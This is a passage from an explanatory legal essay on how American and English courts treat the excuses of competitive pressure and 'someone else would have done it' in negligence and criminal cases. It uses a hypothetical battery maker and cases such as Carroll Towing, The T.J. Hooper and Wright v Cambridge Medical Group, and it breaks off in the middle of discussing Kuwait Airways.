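# Competitive pressure and "someone else would have done it" as rejected excuses in negligence and criminal law

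## The arguments and the stages of a case at which they can be raised

People and companies accused of causing harm often argue that the market left them no room to be more careful, or that blaming them makes little sense because a rival would have done the same thing or something worse. American and English courts rarely accept either argument as a full answer to a negligence claim or a criminal charge. They do hear both arguments at several stages of a case, though, and how much these help the defendant depends a good deal on the stage.

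A hypothetical company makes battery packs for electric bicycles. Its engineers want eight more weeks to test whether the packs overheat. A rival will start selling a similar pack in three weeks, so the company skips the tests and ships its own. One of its packs catches fire in a hallway and burns a tenant. The tenant sues, and a prosecutor opens an investigation.

The company might make the competitive-pressure argument that an eight-week delay would have lost it the season's orders and put it out of business. This is a claim about the company's own options, mostly about money, and the tenant's lawyers can check it against the company's books.

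Or the company might say that the shops would have sold the rival's pack instead, that the rival had skipped the same tests, and that the hallway would have burned anyway. This replacement argument depends on a prediction about what other people would have done, so a company could make it whatever its finances.

The most ambitious version is the worse-replacement argument. The company says that the rival's pack had no temperature cut-off, so reaching the shops first prevented fires. This contradicts the replacement argument, since the harm without the company could not have been both equal to the actual harm and greater than it, but people easily confuse the two arguments in conversation.

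The arguments also fail for different reasons. The competitive-pressure argument usually fails because courts judge care by what a reasonable manufacturer would do, and skipping safety tests does not become reasonable because a manufacturer cannot survive otherwise. The replacement argument usually fails because the alternative it describes is not specific enough. Under the but-for test (would the harm have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct?), a general prediction that somebody would have sold something dangerous does not show that a rival's faulty pack would have been in this tenant's hallway. The worse-replacement argument fails because the company normally had lawful ways to prevent the rival's fires. It could have finished its tests and reported the rival to the regulator.

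*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing cut costs, held to its schedule and avoided slowing the production line for its 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months and killed 346 people. The staff treated the pressure as part of what went wrong. They also found that Boeing had withheld test data from the regulator showing that one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in a simulator, where federal guidelines assume four. Competition may explain a rushed schedule, but it is much harder to see how it could excuse withholding that result. Companies building frontier AI face similar pressure, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*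 (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that negligence law already applies to them.

### What the other side has to prove

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person sues, usually for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements, all of which the plaintiff must ordinarily prove:

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. The battery company owed one to people whom its packs might foreseeably burn.
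- Breach: the defendant took too little care. Skipping the overheating tests is the obvious candidate.
- Causation: the breach caused the injury. The plaintiff must show that the injury would not have occurred but for the breach, and also that the link was direct enough (lawyers call this proximate cause), which typically limits liability to harm the defendant could have foreseen.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a kind of injury that the law recognises. Burns qualify. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for lost revenue alone.

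The plaintiff has to show that each of these is more likely than not. In America, whether someone was negligent is almost always a question for the jury, according to Lumen Learning's introduction to the subject. In England, a judge sitting alone now decides most such claims.

Some claims do not require breach. Under strict products liability, a person injured by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller without showing carelessness, so a plea that more care was unaffordable would seem irrelevant. In practice the distinction from negligence is less clear because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, products liability mixes strict standards with others that look a lot like negligence, in proportions that vary from state to state.

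A crime has different elements, which the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt: forbidden conduct, normally a guilty state of mind, and for some crimes a result, such as a death. For those crimes causation matters again, because the prosecution must prove that the defendant caused the result, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 2 Key facts checklist*, a summary for students of English law. Selling a product that breaches a safety regulation may be a complete offence even if nobody is hurt, in which case the argument that the fire would have happened anyway is irrelevant.

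The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's 1962 model for state legislatures, has four grades of mental state: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A reckless person consciously disregards "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and a negligent one should have been aware of such a risk and was not. An executive who read the engineers' memo and shipped anyway may have been reckless, while one who never asked about testing may have been negligent. Both grades also require a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, which is more than the tenant has to show in the civil suit. Because the risk must be "unjustifiable", the company can raise its reasons for running it, including competitive ones, before any defences are considered.

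### Justification, excuse and mitigation

Even if the prosecution can prove every element of the offence, the defendant may still have a defence. Lawyers classify defences by what the defendant claims about the act.

A justification is a claim that the act was right, or at least permitted, in the circumstances. In the federal case *United States v. Lopez* (1987), Judge Lynch gave the example of someone who burns a cornfield to stop a forest fire from reaching a town of 10,000 people. The burning meets the definition of arson, but it is not a crime because it avoids a greater harm.

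A defendant who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame for it. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Keshia Dixon had bought guns while under indictment and lied on the forms. She pleaded duress, saying that her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she refused, and did not claim that her conduct was right.

Mitigation is a reason for a lighter punishment after conviction. For example, a courier might carry drugs because a gang has threatened to burn the courier's van. English courts have accepted duress only where the threat was of death or serious injury, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. The courier is therefore guilty, but the judge can take the threat into account in the sentence. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation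 in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner describes a general pattern in which a defence that failed at trial can return as a mitigating factor, and courts that strictly limit defences are relaxed about what they will hear in mitigation.

Justification and excuse both lead to acquittal, so the distinction between them may not be worth drawing. According to the treatise section *Justification versus Excuse*, the drafters of the Model Penal Code doubted that they could draw it sensibly and thought the added complexity would outweigh the benefit. Gardner concedes that some cases are hard to place, such as a fire engine that runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a crash.

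The difference between a justification and an excuse mattered in *Lopez*. In November 1986 Ronald McIntosh landed a helicopter in the recreation yard of a federal prison and flew off with a prisoner, Samantha Lopez. Lopez claimed to have fled threats of death or serious injury. If the threats justified the escape, McIntosh had not assisted a crime, but if they only excused Lopez, he could still be guilty, because an excuse protects only the person who has it. Judge Lynch treated this as a justification because Lopez claimed to have made the correct choice, rather than to have been too frightened to make it.

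Of the competitors' arguments, the worse-replacement argument is an attempt at justification, because the company claims that shipping was the better thing to do overall. A criminal court that accepted it would tend to clear the suppliers and managers who helped as well. The competitive-pressure argument, as a defence to a crime, is usually closer to an excuse, because the company claims that it had no real choice. A company that makes the plain replacement argument disputes causation, one of the elements, by claiming that its act made no difference, so this argument is neither a justification nor an excuse.

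A defendant with a good justification may still have to pay damages in a civil case. Justia's *Torts Cases Outline* states the rule from *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* that someone who deliberately damages another's interests to protect their own may have the privilege of private necessity and still be liable for the damage. A firm that harmed others to save itself is not obviously in a better position than such a defendant.

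The classification also affects who has to prove what. The prosecution must prove causation where it is an element, so a defendant who disputes it need only leave the jury with a reasonable doubt. In *Dixon*, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant had to prove duress by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). In England, once the defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove duress beyond reasonable doubt.

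The reasoning in *Dixon* has some bearing on commercial defendants. Dixon's lawyers argued that someone acting under threats cannot have the guilty mind that the crime requires. The Court disagreed because Dixon knew that the statements were false and that the purchase was illegal, whatever the reason for it. By the same logic, an executive who ships a product because a rival is about to ship still knows that nobody has tested it.

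### Where each argument fits

| Stage | Question for the court | Arguments a defendant can try |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Did the defendant take less care than a reasonable person would? | Competitive pressure, as part of the cost of taking more care |
| Causation | Would the harm have happened without the wrongful conduct? | Replacement |
| Necessity | Was breaking the law the only way to avoid a greater evil? | Worse replacement; competitive pressure, if the firm's collapse is the claimed evil |
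| Duress | Did the defendant give way to a threat, normally of death or serious injury? | Competitive pressure |
| Sentence | How much punishment does the defendant deserve? | All three |

The right-hand column lists arguments a defendant can raise, many of which fail. Breach and causation are elements of negligence, but both have counterparts in criminal law. Breach corresponds to the "unjustifiable" risk in recklessness, and causation is also an element of crimes that include a result. Some civil courts award punitive damages in addition to compensation when the defendant's conduct was especially bad, which raises much the same question as sentencing.

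### What "rejected" can mean

A court sometimes rejects an excuse without letting the jury consider it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bailey* (1980), prisoners who had escaped from the District of Columbia jail offered evidence of fires, beatings and death threats. But they had stayed free for between one and three and a half months, and they offered no adequate evidence of a genuine effort to surrender. The Court held that when the evidence on one element of a defence would be insufficient even if believed, the jury need not hear testimony on the others. So no jury decided whether conditions in the jail were bad enough to justify leaving. Similarly, Lynch did not let McIntosh, the helicopter pilot, argue necessity on the charges of air piracy and using a weapon, because McIntosh had made no showing that he lacked a lawful alternative to those two crimes. Lynch did let him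 argue it on the charge of aiding the escape.

English judges can also withdraw a defence from the jury, within limits the Court of Appeal set out in *Regina v Dean Paul Hammond* (2013). Hammond had walked out of prison and claimed duress by another inmate. In withdrawing the defence, the trial judge seems to have been influenced by a conflict between Hammond's police interview and his later defence statement. The Court of Appeal held that this would have been the wrong reason, because a judge must take the defendant's account at its highest, however unlikely the jury is to believe it, and ask whether it would amount to a defence if true. Hammond still lost because, on his own account, the other man would hurt him only if he complained to the authorities, and he had not complained.

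LCCSA's *R v S : R v L (2009)* (2009), a case note from a London solicitors' association, reports that a judge could not rule out a defence of necessity before trial when the parties had not agreed the facts and helpful evidence might still emerge in cross-examination.

A 2025 UK Supreme Court decision applied the same division between questions of law and questions of fact to commercial motives, in a case where the motive counted against the defendants. Hayes and Palombo were accused of rigging the benchmark interest rates LIBOR and EURIBOR. The trial judges had directed the juries that a rate submitted with any regard to the bank's commercial interests was, as a matter of law, not genuine or honest. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because honesty was a question of fact for the jury, and, as 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) recounts, it found the convictions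 unsafe. A judge can still rule that commercial pressure is no defence, because the scope of a defence is a question of law.

In other cases the jury hears the excuse and convicts anyway. In *R v Hasan (Aytach)*, decided by the House of Lords in 2005, the defendant admitted breaking into a house with a knife but said that a violent drug dealer had threatened his family. The trial judge asked the jury whether threats had forced him to act, whether a reasonable person of his age and background would have given way, whether he could have avoided the crime without harm to his family, and whether he had knowingly put himself where such threats were likely. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to nine years. The verdict alone does not show why the jurors rejected the excuse. They may have disbelieved the whole story, or believed it and decided that he had knowingly exposed himself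 to such threats.

Sometimes the excuse is true and relevant but too weak. A jury in the tenant's case could accept every figure in the battery company's accounts, agree that an eight-week delay would have hurt the company badly, and still find that a reasonable manufacturer would have waited. The jury would have rejected the argument only on the facts of that case, so a later manufacturer whose product posed a smaller risk and whose test cost more could make the same argument and win. But if a court has ruled that commercial pressure cannot amount to duress at all, stronger financial evidence would not help a defendant.

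## Cost and market survival in judging whether a risk was reasonable

When the burned tenant sues, the battery company can first bring up its rival on the question of breach, where the jury compares the company's conduct with that of a reasonable manufacturer. Reasonable manufacturers do not take every precaution they can think of. Cars would kill fewer people if none could exceed ten miles an hour, but no court expects manufacturers to build them that way. The company may therefore tell the jury what eight more weeks of testing would have cost. It is less clear whether that figure should include the sales it would have lost to the rival.

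Section 3 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that courts often follow, lists three primary factors for judging whether someone used reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. The defendant's wealth and market position are not among them.

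The burden of a precaution usually includes more than its price. A guard can slow a machine, and a heavier battery casing might make a bicycle harder to stop. Delay is also a burden, at least for riders who have to wait for their battery packs.

### The Hand formula and lost sales

Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, in New York Harbor. The lines failed, six barges drifted away together, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, the attendant who should have been on board, had left the evening before.

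The barge's owner wanted compensation, and Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury it will do if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

Hand never put numbers into the formula. The burden he discussed was mainly the restriction on the attendant's freedom, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and held only that someone should have been aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. The barge's owner recovered two thirds of the loss from the sinking and bore the rest.

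Suppose a manufacturer can fix a defect for $5 million. The fix would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%, but the delay would cost the manufacturer $30 million in sales to rivals. The fix would reduce the expected harm from $20 million to $10 million, and this $10 million reduction is the figure to compare with the burden.

| What the burden includes | Burden | Expected saving | Is the fix due? |
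|---|---|---|---|
| The fix alone | $5 million | $10 million | Yes |
| The fix and all the lost sales | $35 million | $10 million | No |
| The fix and the lost profit, at a 40% margin | $17 million | $10 million | No |
| The fix and the lost profit, at a 10% margin | $8 million | $10 million | Yes |

The second row overstates the manufacturer's loss, because a company that sells fewer products also spends less on making them. It loses only the profit on those sales. If the profit margin is below about 17%, reasonable care requires the fix even if lost profit counts in full. Above that, the result depends on whether a court should count lost profit at all.

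Economists have a fairly strong argument that sales lost to competitors should not count as a cost of taking a precaution. On the economic reading of the Hand formula, which Richard Posner did much to popularise in the 1970s, negligence law aims to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions to everyone. When a customer buys from a rival instead, profit is transferred from one company to another, whereas the time engineers spend on a safety fix can't be used for anything else. William Bishop used similar reasoning in 1982 to explain why negligence law so rarely compensates purely financial losses. A company cannot sue a competitor just for taking its customers, so it would be odd if the same loss could justify a risk of injuring strangers.

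A simpler objection to counting lost sales does not depend on economics. The company would lose the $30 million only because its rivals are not also delaying sales to make the fix. If every manufacturer had to make it, all would be delayed and none would lose those sales to the others. A court that counted the loss would require less care from a company with careless rivals than from a monopolist, and two companies could each excuse skipping the fix on the ground that the other had skipped it.

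The transfer argument has limits, because some buyers may like the rival's product less or pay more for it, and their loss counts toward the burden. In the example, if switching left buyers worse off by $3 million in total, the burden would be $8 million and the fix would still be required. If the product were a medicine with no rival, the delay could harm patients' health, which would weigh much more. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability for AI developers partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people.

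Diverted sales can also shift the danger to a rival's product. If that product is as likely to cause an accident as the unfixed one, the fix saves less than $10 million, because some customers will buy the rival's product instead. The manufacturer would need evidence about that product and those customers, and it would be strange to reward the rival's carelessness. Early profits also often pay for research, so a company that expects to lose them may invest less in new products.

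In an ordinary negligence case, the defendant's survival is not a separate test, even if the delay would bankrupt the manufacturer. Some regulators, by contrast, have to consider whether an industry can afford a proposed rule. Bankruptcy has some real costs, such as legal fees, idle factories and months in which workers look for other jobs. But competitors will gain much of what the owners lose, and someone usually finds another use for the factory.

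The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability comes closest to a direct legal answer. Under its commentary on defective designs, a court may weigh how a safer design would affect production costs, the product's durability and appearance, and consumers' range of choice. It may not weigh the negative effect of liability on corporate earnings or any loss of jobs in the industry. These exclusions concern the consequences of liability rather than of a delayed launch, so the commentary does not quite settle the example. It does suggest that a manufacturer should base its argument on what its customers would lose rather than on its own profits.

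Courts seldom have to rule on the point more precisely than that. American judges rarely give juries the Hand formula, and a verdict of "negligent" does not show which costs the jury counted as part of the burden. A juror could privately give the lost season some weight, or could be so offended by the comparison of sales with burns that the argument hurts the company.

### When the whole industry takes the same risk

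Companies under competitive pressure often add that nobody else in the business takes the precaution either. Hand had dealt with this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Radio forecasts warned of worsening weather, and several other tows took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs carried on because their only radios were private sets that did not work. Two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey.

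The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one line among the coastal carriers had. Hand still held the tugs liable. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that their "universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

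These sentences go further than the case required. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so sailing without them was not a settled custom. A suitable set was available "at small cost", so Hand did not have to consider a precaution expensive enough to put a careful company at a serious disadvantage. The fact that one line supplied radios was some evidence that a carrier could afford them. A defendant whose competitors had all tried a precaution and gone bankrupt would have a better case than the tug owner.

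Later courts have nevertheless relied on the broad version. The citation list in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* includes a 1999 Ohio appeal over a train derailment and a 2000 federal case from New York in which an expert witness conceded that a trucker could not ignore temperature instructions merely because they were missing from the bill of lading.

Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) takes the same position. Following the custom of others in like circumstances is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find negligence. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but it isn't conclusive either. In practice, the second rule may carry more weight. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so a frontier AI developer that dropped a test its rivals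 still ran would have difficulty defending that decision.

The important exception is medicine. In malpractice cases, many American courts let professional custom largely set the standard of care, and English courts usually accept a practice if a responsible body of doctors supports it and it has a logical basis. The usual justification is that jurors cannot easily second-guess medical judgment. Companies that skip a precaution to save money or time have a much weaker claim to this deference.

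### When an activity cannot be made safe enough

Sometimes a company says that it did everything it could afford and the product was still dangerous. A court may answer that the company should not have sold the product.

The classic statement of this comes from *Bolton v. Stone* (1951). A batsman had hit a cricket ball out of a ground in Manchester and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. But Lord Reid added that he would not take into account how difficult it was to remove the risk. If people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, he said, they should not play there at all.

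Read literally, this would make the argument about lost sales irrelevant once a risk is substantial. English law is less strict. In *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, Gilles (2002) found no context in which judges must ignore costs and impose liability merely because the defendant created a substantial foreseeable risk. Some judges do no explicit balancing and instead imagine what a reasonable person would have done. Those who do balance often require a precaution unless its cost is disproportionate to the benefit. This standard is still more demanding than the Hand formula. Under the Hand formula, a defendant need not take a precaution that costs $11 million and saves $10 million, but an English judge might well require it.

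Lord Reid himself mentioned expense in a later case, in which a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour and welding sparks set it alight. According to *The Wagon Mound No.2*, the Privy Council found the shipowners in breach because a fire, though unlikely, would be serious and would have cost nothing to prevent. Reid explained that a reasonable person might neglect even a small risk only for a good reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it.

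In *Latimer v. AEC* (1953), the House of Lords was also reluctant to require a factory to close. A storm had flooded the floor and left it slippery. The employer spread all the sawdust it had, but a worker slipped on an uncovered patch. Lord Porter thought closing the factory would have been a drastic step, and the worker lost. English courts can therefore take commercial disruption into account, at least when the danger is modest and temporary and the employer has already done most of what it could.

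Courts give profit less weight than rescue, however. In *Watt v. Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firefighters hurrying to free a woman trapped under a vehicle carried a heavy jack on a lorry that was not equipped to hold it. The jack slipped and injured one of them. The Court of Appeal held that the emergency justified the risk. Lord Justice Denning remarked that a commercial enterprise with no emergency would have lost, because making a profit is very different from saving life or limb.

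Since 2006 a statute has allowed courts in England and Wales to consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a "desirable activity". A struggling company could try to rely on this, but it would need to show that the activity itself would stop, which is hard to do if it also argues that rivals would take over the activity.

*Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), from the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, is the American case that goes furthest towards a duty to stop selling. Catherine Lance took Redux, an appetite suppressant, for several months in 1997 and died of pulmonary hypertension, a lung disease, in 2004. Her mother claimed that Redux was too dangerous for anyone to use and that Wyeth had been negligent in marketing it at all. She did not complain about the warnings on the packet.

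Wyeth argued that the law recognised only two kinds of claim over a prescription drug, one for impurities and one for inadequate warnings. The Pennsylvania court disagreed, by four votes to two according to The Legal Intelligencer's *Drugmakers May Face Liability For Design Defects in Pa. Court*. Justice Saylor, for the majority, described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum that runs from a warning, to a stronger warning, to not marketing the product, or withdrawing it once the manufacturer knows or should know that nobody should use it.

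A trade group supporting Wyeth put the average cost of bringing a new drug to market at over $1 billion, and Wyeth said that liability would discourage research. Saylor replied that Wyeth had not discussed the value of its patents, which can keep competitors out for up to twenty years, and had given no empirical information about how such lawsuits affected the industry. Without that information, the court could not tell whether immunity would do more good than harm, and he thought the legislature was better placed to decide.

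Bexis (2014), writing on a blog about drug and medical-device litigation, objected that the court had invented a claim, because every earlier Pennsylvania decision had required a feasible alternative design, a safer way to make the same product. Saylor had already answered a version of this argument from Wyeth. He replied that the company had quoted an earlier decision but left out the words that limited the requirement to plaintiffs who built their case on a safer alternative. Saylor seems right about that decision. But he also treated the question as one the court had never decided, so Bexis has a point about how new the claim was.

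It is easy to read too much into *Lance*, because the court was deciding only whether the claim could proceed and had to assume that the allegations were true, including that Redux's risks outweighed its benefits for every class of patient. Saylor acknowledged that the questions would be harder if a drug had kept its approval and doctors were still prescribing it. Most dangerous products are useful to someone, as the battery company's packs are, so the tenant would probably do better to argue that the company should have finished the tests than that nobody should sell such packs.

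### When the defendant's own means count

In a few situations courts do ask what the particular defendant could afford. The leading case is *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), a Privy Council appeal from Australia. Lightning set fire to a tall red gum tree on Goldman's land. He had it cut down but left it to burn itself out, when he could have put the fire out with water. The fire spread to his neighbours' land, and the Privy Council held him liable.

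The judges thought it unfair to demand the same effort from every landowner when nature had caused the danger. An occupier must do what is reasonable in "his individual circumstances", so an owner who is frail or poor need not do as much as one who is fit or rich. This did not help Goldman, who could have doused the tree fairly easily. A later court, quoted in Alexi's *the duty of care of landowners*, was not bound by the principle but found it persuasive.

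The English Court of Appeal adopted the rule in *Leakey v. National Trust* (1980), after earth from a natural mound slid towards houses in Somerset. It wanted judges to consider the parties' resources only broadly, without investigating their finances in detail. In *Holbeck Hall Hotel v. Scarborough Borough Council* (2000), after part of a hotel collapsed in a landslip, the same court held that the council, which owned the land below, was not liable for a disaster much larger than it could have foreseen without expensive geological surveys. In *Abbahall v. Smee* (2002), however, the owner of an upstairs flat had to pay half the cost of repairing a roof that protected both her and the business below, despite her limited means.

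These owners faced a hazard they had not created. The battery company made its own packs and chose when to sell them, so it cannot easily rely on the same exception. The exception would more plausibly cover a small firm that discovers an old landslip or a natural gas leak on its site and cannot pay for the full repair. Even then, the firm might have to warn the neighbours or let them do the work.

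Public services also get some allowance for limited budgets. In *Knight v. Home Office* (1990), the High Court did not expect a prison's hospital wing to match the staffing of a specialist psychiatric hospital. The judge warned that neither a government department nor a private organisation could use a lack of funds as a complete defence. Unlike a prison, which must take the people courts send to it, a company can usually postpone a launch.

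### "Unjustifiable" risk in criminal law

Under § 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness and criminal negligence require an "unjustifiable" risk, so the company can give a criminal jury its reason for shipping early without satisfying the narrow rules of necessity or duress. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was unjustifiable, and the jury must consider the nature and purpose of the defendant's conduct when deciding whether it was a gross deviation from proper standards.

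The drafters' standard example of a justified risk is surgery. A surgeon may know that an operation will probably kill the patient and still act properly if the patient has no safer chance. Driving fast to a hospital can also be justified, within limits. Ordinary business can justify some risk too. A contractor who builds enough bridges can expect that a worker will eventually die on one of them, but building bridges with proper precautions is not reckless. The risk is justified mostly by the usefulness of the bridges and the care taken, so it would not follow that a contractor could leave out the safety harnesses to win a bid.

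The Colorado Supreme Court applied this kind of weighing in *People v. Hall* (2000), under a definition of recklessness that resembles the Code's. A ski-lift operator had skied very fast down a slope, lost control and killed another skier. The court compared the danger with the purpose of the conduct, his own enjoyment, and held that there was enough evidence for a trial. Profit is probably a better reason than enjoyment for taking a risk, since companies tend to earn it by providing something customers want. But a court that followed *Hall* would still have to ask whether skipping the tests benefited anyone besides the company.

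When Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, the company defended the Pinto by comparing it with other small cars of its time. Three young women had died in 1978 when another vehicle struck their Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. The statute required an "unjustifiable disregard" of harm and a substantial deviation from acceptable standards of conduct. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980, but it is unclear whether the comparison persuaded them, because Ford also disputed the speed of the collision and defended its recall efforts.

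The requirement of a gross deviation may help companies more than the word "unjustifiable" does. Suppose a precaution costs $9 million and would prevent $10 million in expected harm. Skipping it fails the Hand formula, so a civil jury could find negligence, but it would be hard to call such a close misjudgment a gross deviation. In the earlier example, with lost sales left out, the fix would prevent harm worth twice its cost. The prosecution would have a stronger case there, especially if the executives had seen the figures, but a conviction would still be well short of certain.

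English law reaches a similar result using different tests. For offences of recklessness, the House of Lords held in *R v. G* (2003) that the defendant must have been aware of the risk, and that taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances known to the defendant. Gross negligence manslaughter does not require awareness. The prosecution must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care, and that the breach caused a death, created a serious and obvious risk of death, and was bad enough to be criminal. In the leading case, *R v. Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. Lord Mackay left juries to decide whether conduct was bad enough "in all the circumstances".

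A commercial reason can therefore come up twice in an English manslaughter trial, first when the jury decides whether there was a breach and again when it decides how bad the breach was. The test does not use the word "unjustifiable", but the jury makes much the same judgment. The offence would not apply to the tenant, who survived.

Industry practice has sometimes protected defendants in criminal cases when it might not have protected them in civil ones. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry described pressure on crews to sail early. In 1990 a judge stopped the manslaughter case against the company and its senior staff, partly because the evidence did not show that competent people in the ferry trade would have seen an obvious risk. Under Hand's approach to civil negligence, the court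 would also have asked whether the whole trade had been too slow to see the risk.

Parliament has since made it easier to use that kind of evidence against companies. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a jury deciding whether a company's breach was gross may consider whether its attitudes, policies or accepted practices encouraged the failure or made people tolerate it. An executive who testifies that everyone at the company knew the launch date could not move, whatever the engineers found, might give the prosecution its best evidence.

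## When a defendant says someone else would have caused the same harm

If the jury decides that the battery company should have finished its tests, the tenant still has to prove that skipping them caused the burns. The company can then bring up its rival again, arguing that a neighbour would have bought the rival's pack and the hallway would have burned anyway.

The argument that someone else would have done it is strongest on causation, because the usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Courts still reject the argument in most cases by limiting which hypothetical events a defendant may rely on. They usually exclude wrongs that other people might have committed but didn't.

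### The but-for test

To apply the but-for test, a court has to:

1. identify the harm, here the tenant's burns;
2. identify the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct, which is the skipped tests rather than the whole business of making battery packs;
3. imagine the same events with proper conduct in place of the wrongful part;
4. decide whether the harm would still have happened.

If the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct, that conduct did not cause it, and the defendant is not liable for it. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman went to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty sent him home without seeing him. The tea contained arsenic, and he died. His widow lost her claim although the doctor had been negligent, because the hospital could not have given an antidote in time.

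The test, read literally, might clear the battery company too. If the company's prediction is right, the rival's pack would have burned the tenant had the company sold none. The defence would then get stronger as more manufacturers skipped the tests. If ten manufacturers all skipped them, each could point to the other nine, and a customer burned by one of their packs could not recover damages from any of them.

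One way to answer the defendant is to describe the harm more precisely. The rival's pack would have caught fire at a different time, so *this* fire would not have happened. Courts do consider timing. In *R v Dyson* (1908), a father had injured a child who was already dying of meningitis, and the English judges accepted that hastening a death counts as causing it. But if the description is too precise, nearly everything becomes a cause, including the shop assistant who delayed the sale by a minute. Courts therefore rely more on the third step, where they decide what the imagined world contains.

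### What goes into the imagined world

To decide whether carelessness caused harm, courts normally ask what would have happened if the same person had acted carefully. In *Phethean-Hubble v Coles* (2012), a driver going five miles an hour over the limit had hit a cyclist. The Court of Appeal considered what would have happened if the same driver had been on the same road at a safe speed. If it had instead imagined the road without the car, speeding would have counted as a cause of every crash involving a speeding driver. One judge added that, realistically, a driver already in breach should have to show that the accident would also have happened at a safe speed.

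The court would compare what the battery company did with what would have happened if it had finished its tests. During the eight weeks of testing, though, the neighbour might have bought the rival's untested pack. The company's argument depends on whether the court will include that purchase, and the rival's carelessness, in what would have happened.

English courts have considered this argument most carefully in medical cases. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords considered a doctor's failure to attend a child with breathing difficulties. The doctor said that attending would have made no difference, because she would not have put a tube into the child's airway. Both sides accepted that she could not rely on a second breach of duty, so her argument would fail if leaving out the tube would itself have been negligent. The family lost because the court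 accepted expert evidence that a competent doctor might properly have left it out.

*Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011) extended this to somebody else's breach. A GP negligently waited from 15 to 17 April to refer a child to hospital, and the hospital then negligently failed to treat her properly for several days. Her hip was permanently damaged. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the GP's practice because he thought the hospital would have treated her negligently even if she had arrived on time.

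The Court of Appeal reversed this by a majority. Jock Mackenzie's *Update: clinical negligence* sets out the court's two answers. The factual answer was that the court should presume the hospital would have treated her competently, and the practice had not rebutted that presumption. Different doctors might have been on duty on the 15th, and her condition was easier to diagnose then.

The other answer was that she could have sued the hospital if it had failed her after a prompt referral. The GP's delay deprived her of either proper treatment or a claim for the lack of it, so the practice could not avoid liability by arguing that the hospital would have been negligent anyway.

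This second answer matters more for competitors. A company can often prove that its rival was careless, because the rival was selling the same untested product to other people. That would probably rebut any presumption that the rival would have behaved well, but it would also show that the tenant would have had a good claim against the rival. However, Lord Justice Elias dissented in *Wright*, and a company might argue that a claim against a bankrupt rival would have been worthless.

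Courts do take into account wrongs that other people have actually committed. The arsenic in *Barnett* was already in the watchman's body when he reached the hospital, so the court had to consider it, whoever put it there.

### Kuwait Airways and the second thief

The House of Lords dealt most directly with the claim that someone else would have caused the same harm in *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002). Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Iraqi government ordered Iraqi Airways to fly ten of Kuwait Airways' aircraft to Iraq. A decree in September purported to give Iraqi Airways the Kuwaiti company's assets. Coalition bombing then destroyed four of the aircraft at Mosul or damaged them beyond repair. The other six went to Iran, which later returned them for payment.

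Kuwait Airways sued in London for conversion, the tort of treating someone else's property as one's own. Iraqi Airways replied that the Iraqi government would have kept the aircraft anyway and sent them to the same airfields.

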